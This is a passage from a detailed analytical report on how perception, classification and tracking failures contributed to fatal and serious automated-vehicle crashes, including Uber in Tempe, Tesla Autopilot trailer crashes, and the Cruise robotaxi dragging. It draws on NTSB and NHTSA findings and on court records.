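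If the labels had changed as they did but the software had kept the pedestrian's history, then by 2.5 seconds before impact it would have had 2.7 seconds of lidar positions, in which she had walked about 4.3 m sideways. That is slightly more than the width of a lane, and no vehicle or bicycle following its lane moves like that. A well-designed predictor would have dropped the lane-following goal by then, with about 0.4 seconds left before the braking deadline. It is unknown whether Uber's would have done so. While the label was "other", the history would have made no difference unless Uber had also changed the rule that such objects are static.

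Adding the missing crossing goal and changing nothing else would not have helped Herzberg, because that goal applies only to objects labelled as pedestrians.

Testing causes this way can rule out faults that mattered. If two faults were each enough to spoil the prediction, fixing only one would not have saved her, so neither would count as a cause. That may be true here, because the history reset removed the evidence that she was crossing, and the lane goal may have overridden whatever evidence was left. It would be odd to conclude that neither contributed to her death. It is more defensible to say that the faulty prediction as a whole was a necessary cause, and that the reset was one of several contributors to that prediction, though how much it contributed is uncertain.

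### Uber's re-run with new software

Uber came closest to testing this directly. At the NTSB's request, it ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. According to the company, the new version would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her.

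That version included both repairs to path prediction described earlier, the retained history and the crossing goal. Uber had also changed how the software combined sensor data, ended action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only make an impact less severe, and raised the jerk limit.

The NTSB says the September version also included "other changes", which it does not list. Because the run included all of these changes, it cannot isolate the effect of the history reset, and it may not have tested that repair at all. If the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from 4.5 seconds and kept that label, there was no later label change to test whether her history was retained. The new braking rules probably didn't matter either, since 4 seconds is well ahead of the old deadline of about 2.1. The run mostly supports the claim that early recognition as a pedestrian, together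 with a prediction that pedestrians may cross, would have been enough.

Uber also had six months to work on the software after the crash and knew which scene it had to handle. The NTSB reports Uber's result but does not describe an independent replication. A more informative experiment would replay the same data through the original software with one rule changed at a time, then with pairs of rules changed. Neither Uber nor the NTSB published such an experiment.

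The repairs could have caused more false alarms, which were Uber's reason for suppressing braking. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, a speed from which the car can stop in about 11 m under the new limits, compared with 32 m from 44.6 mph. The software doesn't need to predict nearly as far ahead at the lower speed, so the result is weak evidence of how the repairs would have worked on Mill Avenue. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, after moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

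### The explanation from May 2018

In May 2018, before the NTSB had published anything, the technology news site The Information gave a different account of the software's failure, reporting that Uber executives blamed the way the company had tuned it. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash*, relayed the claim that the system had detected Herzberg in its path but decided that "it didn't need to react right away". Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw* explained that a car has to ignore things like plastic bags, and that Uber had supposedly gone too far in tuning its software to do so.

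The NTSB's findings support part of the executives' account. Uber did hold back braking because it was worried about false alarms, and "didn't need to react right away" is a fair description of action suppression. But the log contains no decision to dismiss Herzberg as harmless debris. The software failed to react mainly because it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. The executives' account made it sound as if the threshold for reacting was set too high, but lowering it would not have corrected the prediction that she would ride along the next lane.

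### Whether a car needs a label to avoid someone

The history reset could do harm only because Uber's predictions depended so heavily on labels. Safety engineers disagreed about whether that dependence was necessary. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) pointed out that discarding an object's trajectory at each new label ruled out the simplest safeguard, which is to detect that the object is on a collision course, whatever it is. He thought that any decent hazard analysis would have caught the problem.

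In the same discussion, Driscoll (2019), an engineer at Honeywell, asked why developers were so preoccupied with classification. He thought a car needs only to distinguish things it must not hit from things it may hit, such as blowing snow or plastic bags. Bishop (2019), chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, sketched a system with no recognition software. Infrared would find warm objects and radar would measure their distance. Once an object was close enough to matter for braking, the system would project the object's current motion forward and react if a collision was possible.

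*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) gives a formal version of the argument. Let O₁, O₂ and so on be the areas that the obstacles occupy at a given moment. The car is safe if it is outside every one of these areas, which is the same as being outside their union, O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … A controller that has the locations of all the occupied areas therefore does not need to identify the obstacles.

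The proof is sound but covers less than it seems to, because obstacles move and a controller that plans ahead must predict which ground they will occupy a few seconds later. Uber's software got this prediction wrong. Bansal and colleagues accept that labels help with predictive tracking, and their own design is meant for cases in which the main software fails to detect an obstacle at all. They include Tempe in their survey of fatal crashes on the grounds that the changing classification led the system to ignore the pedestrian's existence. This is not quite right, since the system tracked her until the impact.

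Another contributor to the mailing list, posting as Ug Free (2019), took the opposing view that classification is mandatory for predicting an object's next move. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Object Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, make the same point with the example that pedestrians, unlike bushes, tend to walk into the road. A person standing still at the kerb has no motion to project, so a system must rely on her classification to predict that she will step out.

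Herzberg was already walking steadily across the road when the car's sensors first detected her. With one second of lidar positions, each uncertain by 10 cm as in the earlier example, a system could have measured her speed to within about 0.14 m/s. Projected over the remaining 4.2 seconds, that gives an error of about 0.6 m in her predicted position when the car arrived, which is small compared with the width of a car. A label-free check like Bishop's could have predicted the collision about 2 seconds before the braking deadline, so the software did not need to know what she was to predict this crash. The label mattered because Uber's rules discarded or overrode the motion data that would have been enough.

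A label-free check can make a car brake for people who are not going to step out. Bansal and colleagues take a cautious approach, looking for overlap between the regions that the car and an obstacle could each occupy before the car can stop. Under Uber's old limits, stopping took about 3.5 seconds, long enough for someone walking at Herzberg's pace to cover 5.7 m. A car that braked for everyone within that distance of its lane would have trouble driving down a city street. Ladkin defended some action suppression on related grounds, arguing that hard braking for no visible reason makes rear-end collisions more likely. Labels can help reduce such false alarms, but a system that uses them can also keep a simple check on motion, so that a wrong or changing label cannot stop it from responding to an obvious collision course.

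### Which cause counts as the main one

Critics of the NTSB have mostly accepted its facts and disputed its ranking of causes. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with the investigators that 72 uneventful trips round the same route were bound to wear down the operator's vigilance. He finds it inexplicable that they named her the probable cause and Uber merely a contributing factor. If almost anyone in that seat would eventually have stopped watching the road, replacing her with another operator would not have removed the danger for long. The NTSB's own evidence partly supports him. The agency says humans are very poor at monitoring automation, and it faults Uber for removing the second operator about five months before the crash. Even so, she chose to watch a television show, and Uber's policy forbade using a phone at the wheel.

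The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* is closer to the NTSB's position. It argues that all prototypes make dangerous mistakes, so the primary fault was poor supervision, including Uber's decision to put that operator in the car alone, and the technical causes were secondary. But it adds that worse software makes a lapse in supervision more likely to end in a death.

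Ranking the software's mistakes against the operator's inattention matters less than it seems, because the risk depended on both. The operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. If the software had been equally likely to mispredict a pedestrian's path at any moment of the trip, roughly a third of those mistakes would have happened while nobody was watching the road. Halving the number of mistakes would have reduced the risk of an unwatched mistake as much as halving the time she spent looking at her phone.

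## What recorded data show in Tesla crashes with crossing trailers

The Tempe log gives the software's label and predicted path for Herzberg through the last seconds before the crash. Investigators have published far less about two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Tesla cars using Autopilot drove under trailers crossing the road. Autopilot is Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features, mainly a cruise control that slows for vehicles ahead and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a Level 2 system.

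The published evidence does not show that the car's label for the truck changed in either crash. There is no sign in that evidence that the car in the first crash detected the truck at all. The evidence on the second crash is mainly one statement from Tesla about inconsistent detection.

### What the car stored at Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Model S was heading east at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across his lanes. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him.

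The car had no standard event data recorder, but it continually saved operating data to a memory card. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla supplied 53 variables and text relating to 42 error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash. The variables included speed, steering angle, pedal position, the state of the automated systems and the distance to a vehicle ahead. The camera images on the card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

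During the 41-minute trip, the cruise control detected a vehicle ahead seven times, but not once in the last 95 seconds. Brown's last input, 111 seconds before impact, raised the set speed. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, although both functions were switched on, according to the recorded data. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

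The NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. It formally found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". Elsewhere in the report, it says that Autopilot cannot detect crossing traffic and, more cautiously, that Level 2 systems of the time could not do so reliably. Only the more cautious wording allows for a system that detects a crossing truck at one moment and loses it the next.

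The missing record is good evidence that the system never acted on the truck, but weaker evidence that the sensors never picked it up. The cruise control looked for vehicles ahead in the same lane, so a radar return that the software discarded early on might not have been recorded. Investigators could not settle this themselves because they needed Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret the data. The NTSB concluded that nobody could verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

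### Tesla's explanations: a bright sky and an overhead sign

Tesla gave two public explanations. In a June 2016 statement printed by Traffic Technology Today, the company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". On 30 June, chief executive Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking (Shepardson, 2016, *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash*). Musk later deleted the message, according to an Associated Press story in the Las Vegas Sun.

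The first explanation concerns the camera and the second concerns the radar, so both could be true. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the regulator's investigation, explains that the car braked automatically in an emergency only if both sensors agreed. A failure of either would have prevented braking. A month after its statement, Tesla was still undecided. An unnamed source told Shepardson that the company had given congressional staff two theories: either the camera and radar had failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and discounted it as it would a bridge.

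The conditions at Williston partly fit the bright-sky explanation. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem, so the sun probably did not blind the camera. But it would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car, and a sunlit white surface can be hard to tell from a bright sky. Investigators recovered no images of the crash that could be used to test this, and the NTSB adopted neither explanation in its findings.

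Neither explanation involves a label that kept changing. In Musk's explanation, the software treated the trailer as a harmless structure above the road, and it could have made that mistake on every radar return.

### Why a trailer is hard to detect from the side

A crossing trailer moves mostly sideways, which radar does not measure directly. Suppose a car travels at speed v while a truck ahead crosses its path at right angles at speed u. For a part of the truck that is still approaching the car's path, at an angle θ from straight ahead, the radar measures

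closing speed = v cos θ + u sin θ

When the truck is straight ahead, θ is zero and the closing speed is v, the car's own speed, just as it would be for a bridge, a road sign or a parked car. The truck's motion makes little difference even when the truck is slightly to one side. In the 2019 crash, the car was travelling at 69 mph and the truck at about 11 mph, so at 3 degrees from straight ahead the truck's motion would have added only 0.6 mph to the closing speed.

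A radar reading from a crossing trailer therefore resembles one from a fixed object. Roads have many fixed metal objects that pose no danger, and a car that braked hard for all of them would cause crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla had designed its radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the Williston trailer was crossing the car's path.

The open space under a trailer adds to the problem. At Williston, a lamp below the trailer's side rail scraped the back of the car's hood, about 3 feet above the ground, so most of the trailer was higher than the hood. In *Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot ‘Blind Spot’*, Morris (2016) reports the journalist Jason Torchinsky's view that the car had a blind spot at that height because its radar was in the nose. Morris compares the crash with a low-speed one in Utah, where an unoccupied Model S using Tesla's Summon feature pulled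 forward into the overhanging tail of a trailer. Tesla warned in its literature that the car might not detect objects hanging from a ceiling.

A blind spot above the hood explains the Utah crash better than the Williston crash. A trailer edge half a metre higher than the radar is 27 degrees above the radar's horizontal at 1 m, but only 0.4 degrees above it at 70 m. At highway speed, the car has to detect the trailer from at least 70 m away, and at that distance the nose radar could well have received a reflection. Tesla also thought this was possible. At long range, the gap under the trailer probably matters more than the blind spot, because a bridge or an overhead sign also appears as a raised metal surface with open road beneath it.

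The camera's processing chip, Mobileye's EyeQ3, classified objects using a large dataset of images showing vehicles from the rear. NHTSA states that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in that dataset, and that complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent classification.

But with cruise control on, the car could brake for an object in its path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. If this function worked as the NTSB describes, failing to recognise the trailer as a vehicle does not fully explain why the car didn't brake. Either the camera or the radar must also have failed to detect the trailer as an object.

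Other manufacturers' systems had the same limitation. In tests for an NHTSA-sponsored project, reported in 2011, automatic braking systems usually recognised crossing vehicles "very late or not at all" before impact. After the Williston crash, NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track, and neither responded effectively to a crossing target. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said it had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

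NHTSA identified no defect because the system had performed as designed, but added that closing the case did not rule one out. Its conclusion is consistent with the evidence that the car failed to identify the truck.

### Inconsistent detection at Delray Beach

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner's Model 3 was heading south through Delray Beach at 69 mph when a truck rolled past a stop sign and crossed in front of it. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath, killing Banner. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives much the same probable cause as at Williston: the truck driver failed to yield, and Banner was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. The NTSB also found that Autopilot's design, which let the driver disengage, and Tesla's failure to limit the system's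 use to suitable conditions contributed to the crash.

The Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* quotes Tesla's statement to the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat" during the crossing. This statement is the main source for what the car detected.

The word "consistently" suggests that the system registered the truck at some moments, but Tesla's statement does not give their number or length. The system may have missed the truck in some frames, or detected it repeatedly without linking the detections into one track. The words "object or threat" are also consistent with the system having tracked the truck for a while without treating it as dangerous.

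A changing label could have contributed to any of these failures, since many trackers link only detections of the same class. But an unfamiliar shape or poor light could have had the same effect even if the label had stayed the same or the software had assigned none. Tesla's statement does not mention labels or whether the software discarded the truck's earlier positions. At Tempe, Uber's software kept detecting Herzberg until the impact but disregarded her tracking history because of a rule about labels. At Delray Beach, the reported problem was detecting and tracking the truck at all, so calling that crash a case of classification instability would go beyond the evidence.

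Footage from the Tesla's forward camera shows the truck crossing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), which reproduces part of the NTSB's brief. The failure was therefore probably in how the software interpreted the images.

The crash also happened before sunrise, so a white trailer against a bright sky cannot explain it. This makes the bright sky a less convincing general explanation for why Autopilot missed crossing trailers, although it could still have mattered at Williston. NHTSA's description of a camera system trained on the rear of vehicles covers Tesla's 2014 to 2016 models. The same weakness could explain the later crash, but that assumes the camera system in Banner's 2018 car was trained the same way, which is a guess.

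### Whether steadier detection would have saved Banner

The Associated Press gives the times of Banner's last actions, and the speeds allow a rough estimate of how long the system had to respond. The distances in the table below assume the car travelled at a steady 69 mph. The estimate for the truck assumes it was about as long as the one at Williston, where the car struck 45 feet (13.8 m) behind the front of the truck. NHTSA described that impact, too, as near the trailer's midpoint.

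| Time before impact | Car's distance from the impact point | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.3 s | 380 m | Banner switches on the cruise control |
| 9.9 s | 305 m | Banner switches on Autosteer |
| 7.7 s | 240 m | Last 7.7 seconds begin, with no force detected on the steering wheel |
| About 2.8 s | 87 m | Front of the truck enters the car's path (estimate) |
| 2.2 s | 68 m | Last moment to stop by braking at 7 m/s² (calculation) |

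The truck would have left the car's path about 1.6 seconds after the time of impact, but allowing for that moves the last braking point by only a metre or two. The system therefore had roughly 0.6 seconds to start braking after the truck entered the car's path. Failing to detect the truck for half a second could have used up most of that time, especially if the software required several detections in a row. A system that predicted the crossing while the truck was still on the driveway would have had longer, but it would have needed to track the truck's sideways movement steadily first.

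Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the Model 3's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. The NTSB's brief also attributes the lack of warning and braking to the system's "design limitations". The car therefore might not have braked even if it had tracked the crossing truck perfectly, in which case inconsistent detection was not a necessary cause of Banner's death.

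However, the design limit and the detection problem may well be connected. Engineers have good reason not to let a car brake hard for objects it cannot detect consistently, because it could then also brake for objects that are not there. If the two are connected, better detection would have been the first step towards a system that could have avoided the crash, but new braking rules would also have been needed.

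The driver was the remaining safeguard, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. The car did not prompt Banner to put his hands back on the wheel. Tesla said they had been off it for too short a time, about 8 seconds, to trigger a warning. Transport Topics' *NTSB: Autopilot Was in Use Before Tesla Hit Semitrailer* quotes an earlier public Tesla statement citing vehicle logs that showed Banner took his hands off the wheel immediately after activating Autopilot. This is evidence of how he used the system but doesn't help explain what the system detected.

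### Evidence from the Delray Beach lawsuit

Banner's widow sued Tesla. In the lawsuit, several engineers testified that Tesla had not changed Autopilot to account for the limitations that contributed to the 2016 crash, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Faces Engineer Claims In Autopilot Fatal Crash Case*. One of them, Chris Payne, said in 2021 that the company knew cars might meet cross traffic but that Autopilot at the time was not designed to detect it.

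The testimony fits the NTSB's finding on Williston. It does not necessarily conflict with Tesla's statement that detection was inconsistent, because a vision system may detect a crossing truck in some frames even if its developers never required it to. But the testimony does make it harder to see the Delray Beach failure as a rare glitch in a function that normally worked.

In 2023, the trial judge, Reid Scott, ruled that the family could seek punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) quotes him as writing that it would be reasonable to conclude that Tesla was "acutely aware" of Autopilot's failure to detect cross traffic. He called the crash "eerily similar" to Brown's. He was deciding which claims a jury could hear and did not rule on whether Tesla was liable.

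An appeals court reversed the ruling in February 2025. Judge Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, wrote that the company could not be held responsible for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist". He also stressed Tesla's repeated warnings to drivers. For punitive damages, Florida requires negligence as serious as in criminal manslaughter, and the court held that the evidence did not show negligence that serious. The decision does not settle whether Autopilot was defective, and the rest of the lawsuit continued, as *Tesla Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Continues in Death of Jeremy Banner* reports.

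The appeal opinion contains no labels, tracks or frame-by-frame detections. It mentions eight similar incidents that Banner's estate identified, in which Autopilot was engaged but failed to prevent a collision. These could bear on whether Tesla had warning of the problem, but the opinion does not describe what the cars detected in any of them. The clearest known warning was Brown's death.

### Warrenton and the data that investigators need

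A third fatal crash followed on 19 July 2023, when a Tesla Model Y struck a tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, killing the car's 57-year-old driver. InsideEVs' *NHTSA Opens Special Probe Into Fatal Tesla Model Y Crash In Virginia* reported that the truck had been trying to turn and that NHTSA suspected the car was using Autopilot. This suspicion is not evidence of how the car perceived the truck, so the crash cannot yet be counted as a case of inconsistent detection or changing labels.

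Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence. In a 2025 trial in Miami over a Tesla that hit a parked vehicle, the plaintiffs' lawyers said data and video showed that Autopilot had detected the vehicle but given no warning (Fortune, 2025). That crash did not involve a crossing trailer, but the claim suggests that Tesla cars can keep evidence of what they detected and what the driver did. Finding out whether labels switched back and forth in the Delray Beach crash would require the vision system's output for each frame, including any class it assigned to the truck and the track ID.

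After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated systems in crashes. It specified that the data must reflect the system's control status and the frequency and duration of its control actions. Such a record would show whether Autopilot was steering or braking, but not necessarily what it had detected.

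## Other crashes in which a person or vehicle was mislabelled or lost

Investigators, lawyers and journalists have recovered at least part of the perception record from several other crashes. No published record shows the same failure as in Tempe, where the car kept detecting a person but disregarded the object's tracking history because it had changed the object's label. A record from a robotaxi in San Francisco shows a fairly similar failure.

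### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the lane of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and paused in the next lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped briefly, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise described her injury as serious. She survived, according to Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

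Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's review together with a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. The table follows Exponent's timeline.

| Time before the robotaxi hit her | Event | Label and track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38.3 s | Lidar first detects her, on the pavement | Pedestrian, tracked |
| 2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph | Pedestrian, tracked |
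| By about 1.9 s | The Nissan is carrying her | Both become intermittent |
| 1.17 s | She separates from the Nissan | Intermittent |
| 0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Intermittent |
| 0.3 s | | Last correct label |
| 0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | Unknown object, inaccurately tracked |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Position wrongly recorded as beside the car |

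The software labelled her correctly and tracked her steadily for about 35 seconds, until the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But when it planned the robotaxi's path, it checked only whether either of them would get in the way, and did not account for where she might end up if the Nissan hit her.

Exponent's figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had reacted to the first collision, although Exponent wrote that it might have hit her anyway. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which gave it 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. At about 18 mph, the robotaxi needed 6 or 7 m to stop, and it was more than 20 m away at the time of the first collision. Software that braked for any collision in the next lane would have had time to stop.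 Most human drivers would not, since Exponent estimates that they take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The software was still labelling and tracking her correctly at that point, so an unstable label did not cause its failure to brake then.

Exponent's published text does not explain why the track then broke up, but a simple tracker of the kind described earlier would have had difficulty following her. When the Nissan hit her, the software estimated her speed at 2.6 mph. A tracker using that figure would have predicted that she would move about 12 cm in the next tenth of a second, but on the hood of a car travelling at 21.7 mph she would have moved almost 1 m. The woman's earlier positions had become misleading, unlike Herzberg's, so keeping them would not have helped much.

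Steadier tracking probably would not have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her either. She came off the Nissan 0.39 seconds before the braking deadline and landed in the lane at the deadline, so the software would have had to predict her fall while she was in the air. If the robotaxi had braked a few tenths of a second earlier, the impact could have been less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

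Losing track of her did more harm after the impact. To choose a response, the robotaxi's collision system looked up the last tracked position of the object it had hit. The lidars that supplied those positions could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the system recorded a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it set off again with her underneath and reached 7.7 mph.

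A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never labelled or tracked them. The robotaxi finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction. Correcting either the recorded position or the map would probably have prevented the dragging.

The intermittent label made no difference to the dragging, because Cruise's collision system treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, including objects with no label. This rule is much safer than Uber's, which treated unknown objects as stationary, and it shows how a design can limit the harm from a bad label.

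Cruise supplied the data, and Exponent could not guarantee that they were complete. The public copy of Exponent's report also omits several pages between the reconstruction of the impact and the stopping-distance calculation. Those pages probably covered the software's labels and tracks in the last 3 seconds. Readers cannot tell which labels the software gave the pedestrian between the correct ones, or whether a new label ever started a new track. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the outside investigations also excluded safety-engineering recommendations from their scope.

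### Fontana and the overturned truck

In 2024, The Wall Street Journal matched state crash reports with records that Tesla had submitted to NHTSA, and pieced together 222 of more than 1,000 crashes. In 31 of them, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to stop or yield for an obstacle, and these crashes accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths. In another 44, the car veered suddenly. These counts describe what the cars did, which is not enough to identify a perception failure. For two of the crashes, both in southern California in 2021, the newspaper also obtained data from the car.

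One of them killed Steven Hendrickson, 35, who was driving to work through Fontana at about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May when his Model 3 hit an overturned truck. The newspaper showed experts its video and partial data. One thought that Tesla had not trained the system on pictures of an overturned double trailer, so it "just didn't know what it was". This explanation is plausible and resembles NHTSA's earlier point about cameras trained on the rear of vehicles, but the expert inferred it rather than reading a label from a log.

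Tesla replied that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel, and that it began braking before impact. If it did brake, the system probably detected an obstacle, but too late. It may have braked without classifying the truck, and the published material doesn't show whether it had detected the truck earlier and then lost track of it.

The data from the other crash, which came from an anonymous hacker, are more informative. A Tesla on Autopilot was approaching a crashed pickup truck near Los Angeles. One of the car's cameras detected the pickup when it came into view, but another did not. The system failed to recognise the pickup as it got closer, and the car hit it at full speed. The newspaper does not report whether anyone was hurt.

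As a possible explanation, the newspaper presents the account of John Bernal, a former Tesla employee who labelled images for training. He said that the cameras were often poorly calibrated, so that a truck in the right place in one camera's view could be 6 feet too far forward or back in another's, or floating above the road. Very small errors could have this effect. If software judges distance from the point where an object meets the road, then

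distance = camera height / tan(angle below horizontal)

For a camera 1.4 m above the road and an object 50 m away, a tilt of 0.1 degrees changes the estimated distance by about 3 m. Poor calibration would make the cameras place the pickup in two different positions, but would not by itself make one camera miss it. Poor calibration could matter if the software discarded detections on which the cameras disagreed, though nothing published shows that this happened. Tesla fired Bernal in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, so he may not be a neutral witness.

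### A pedestrian detected at Key Largo

In the crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla*, the 2025 Miami case, the car detected the parked vehicle and a pedestrian but did not brake. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at around 60 mph, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

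The car had uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla within moments of the crash, but the company told the families' lawyers for years that it did not have the data. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot in a copy of the car's computer. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe the annotated video he made from it. In one frame the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 m) away, and in a later one a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 m) away. The planned path runs straight through the Tahoe, where the couple were standing.

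At 60 mph, these distances give 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from the first distance would have stopped the car almost exactly at the Tahoe. Braking at the same rate from the second would have cut the impact speed to about 33 mph. The software may have detected the Tahoe before the frame the journalists describe, which would have given it more time.

Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed McGee had plenty of time to react. The distances alone don't support that, because 1.9 seconds is less than most drivers need to react to an unexpected hazard at night. But an attentive driver would already have been slowing for the stop sign, and could have noticed the signs and reflectors at the end of the road before the car detected the Tahoe.

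It remains unclear why the car did not brake. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that the car correctly detected that it was about to leave the drivable area but gave no alert. Mary Cummings, an expert on automated vehicles, testified for the plaintiffs that she did not know why the car would not respond to such an obvious danger. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which had taken the car well above the 45 mph limit. In some cars, including the Fords discussed below, pressing the accelerator can override automatic braking. Neither the law school nor the journalists explain whether that happened here.

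The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, and Tesla has appealed. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that the company had deliberately withheld the data. The snapshot is unusually good evidence about perception because an opponent of the manufacturer recovered it and both sides then relied on it in court. According to the published account, the car had detected what mattered, so the failure came later, in how the system planned and responded.

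The law school suggests that the same problem may have recurred in a 2026 Tesla crash, but investigators have not published what the car detected, so there is no basis for calling the crash a perception failure. The car, a Model 3, ran off a residential street into a house and killed Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, Tesla's newer and more capable Level 2 system. The NTSB found from the car's data that he then overrode the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car crashed at more than 70 mph.

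### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust is degrading the cameras' view. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether this software works and warns drivers in time. It upgraded the preliminary investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

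NHTSA's summary is mostly about warnings. Its one finding on perception is that Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Of these two failures, only losing track of a vehicle would count as inconsistent detection. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there were, or how many involved each failure. If the additional crashes are all among the nine, there were at most five.

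This finding does not cover the fatal crash of November 2023. The victim was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, and the finding is about lead vehicles in crashes that NHTSA learned of later. No one has published what the car detected before it hit the pedestrian.

NHTSA believes crashes may also have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its internal data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the degradation software might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

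NHTSA asked Tesla for much more in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July 2026 with answers due by 12 August. For clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, Tesla must give the maximum distance at which the system can detect an object and the maximum distance at which it can classify one. The difference matters for label instability. For example, if a car travelling at 30 m/s could detect a vehicle in fog from 120 m but classify it only from 60 m, it would spend 2 seconds approaching an object it could not reliably label.

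In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. Radar is much less affected by fog and glare, so it could keep tracking an object while the cameras are losing it. The title suggests that someone at Tesla had made a similar argument, but the document is not public.

### The BlueCruise crashes

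*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars. Both were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. The module meant to store what the car detected recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Data from another module show that automatic braking was switched on but that the car never requested it. The NTSB infers that the system did not detect a hazard, but without the missing data nobody can tell whether it detected the Honda and then lost track of it.

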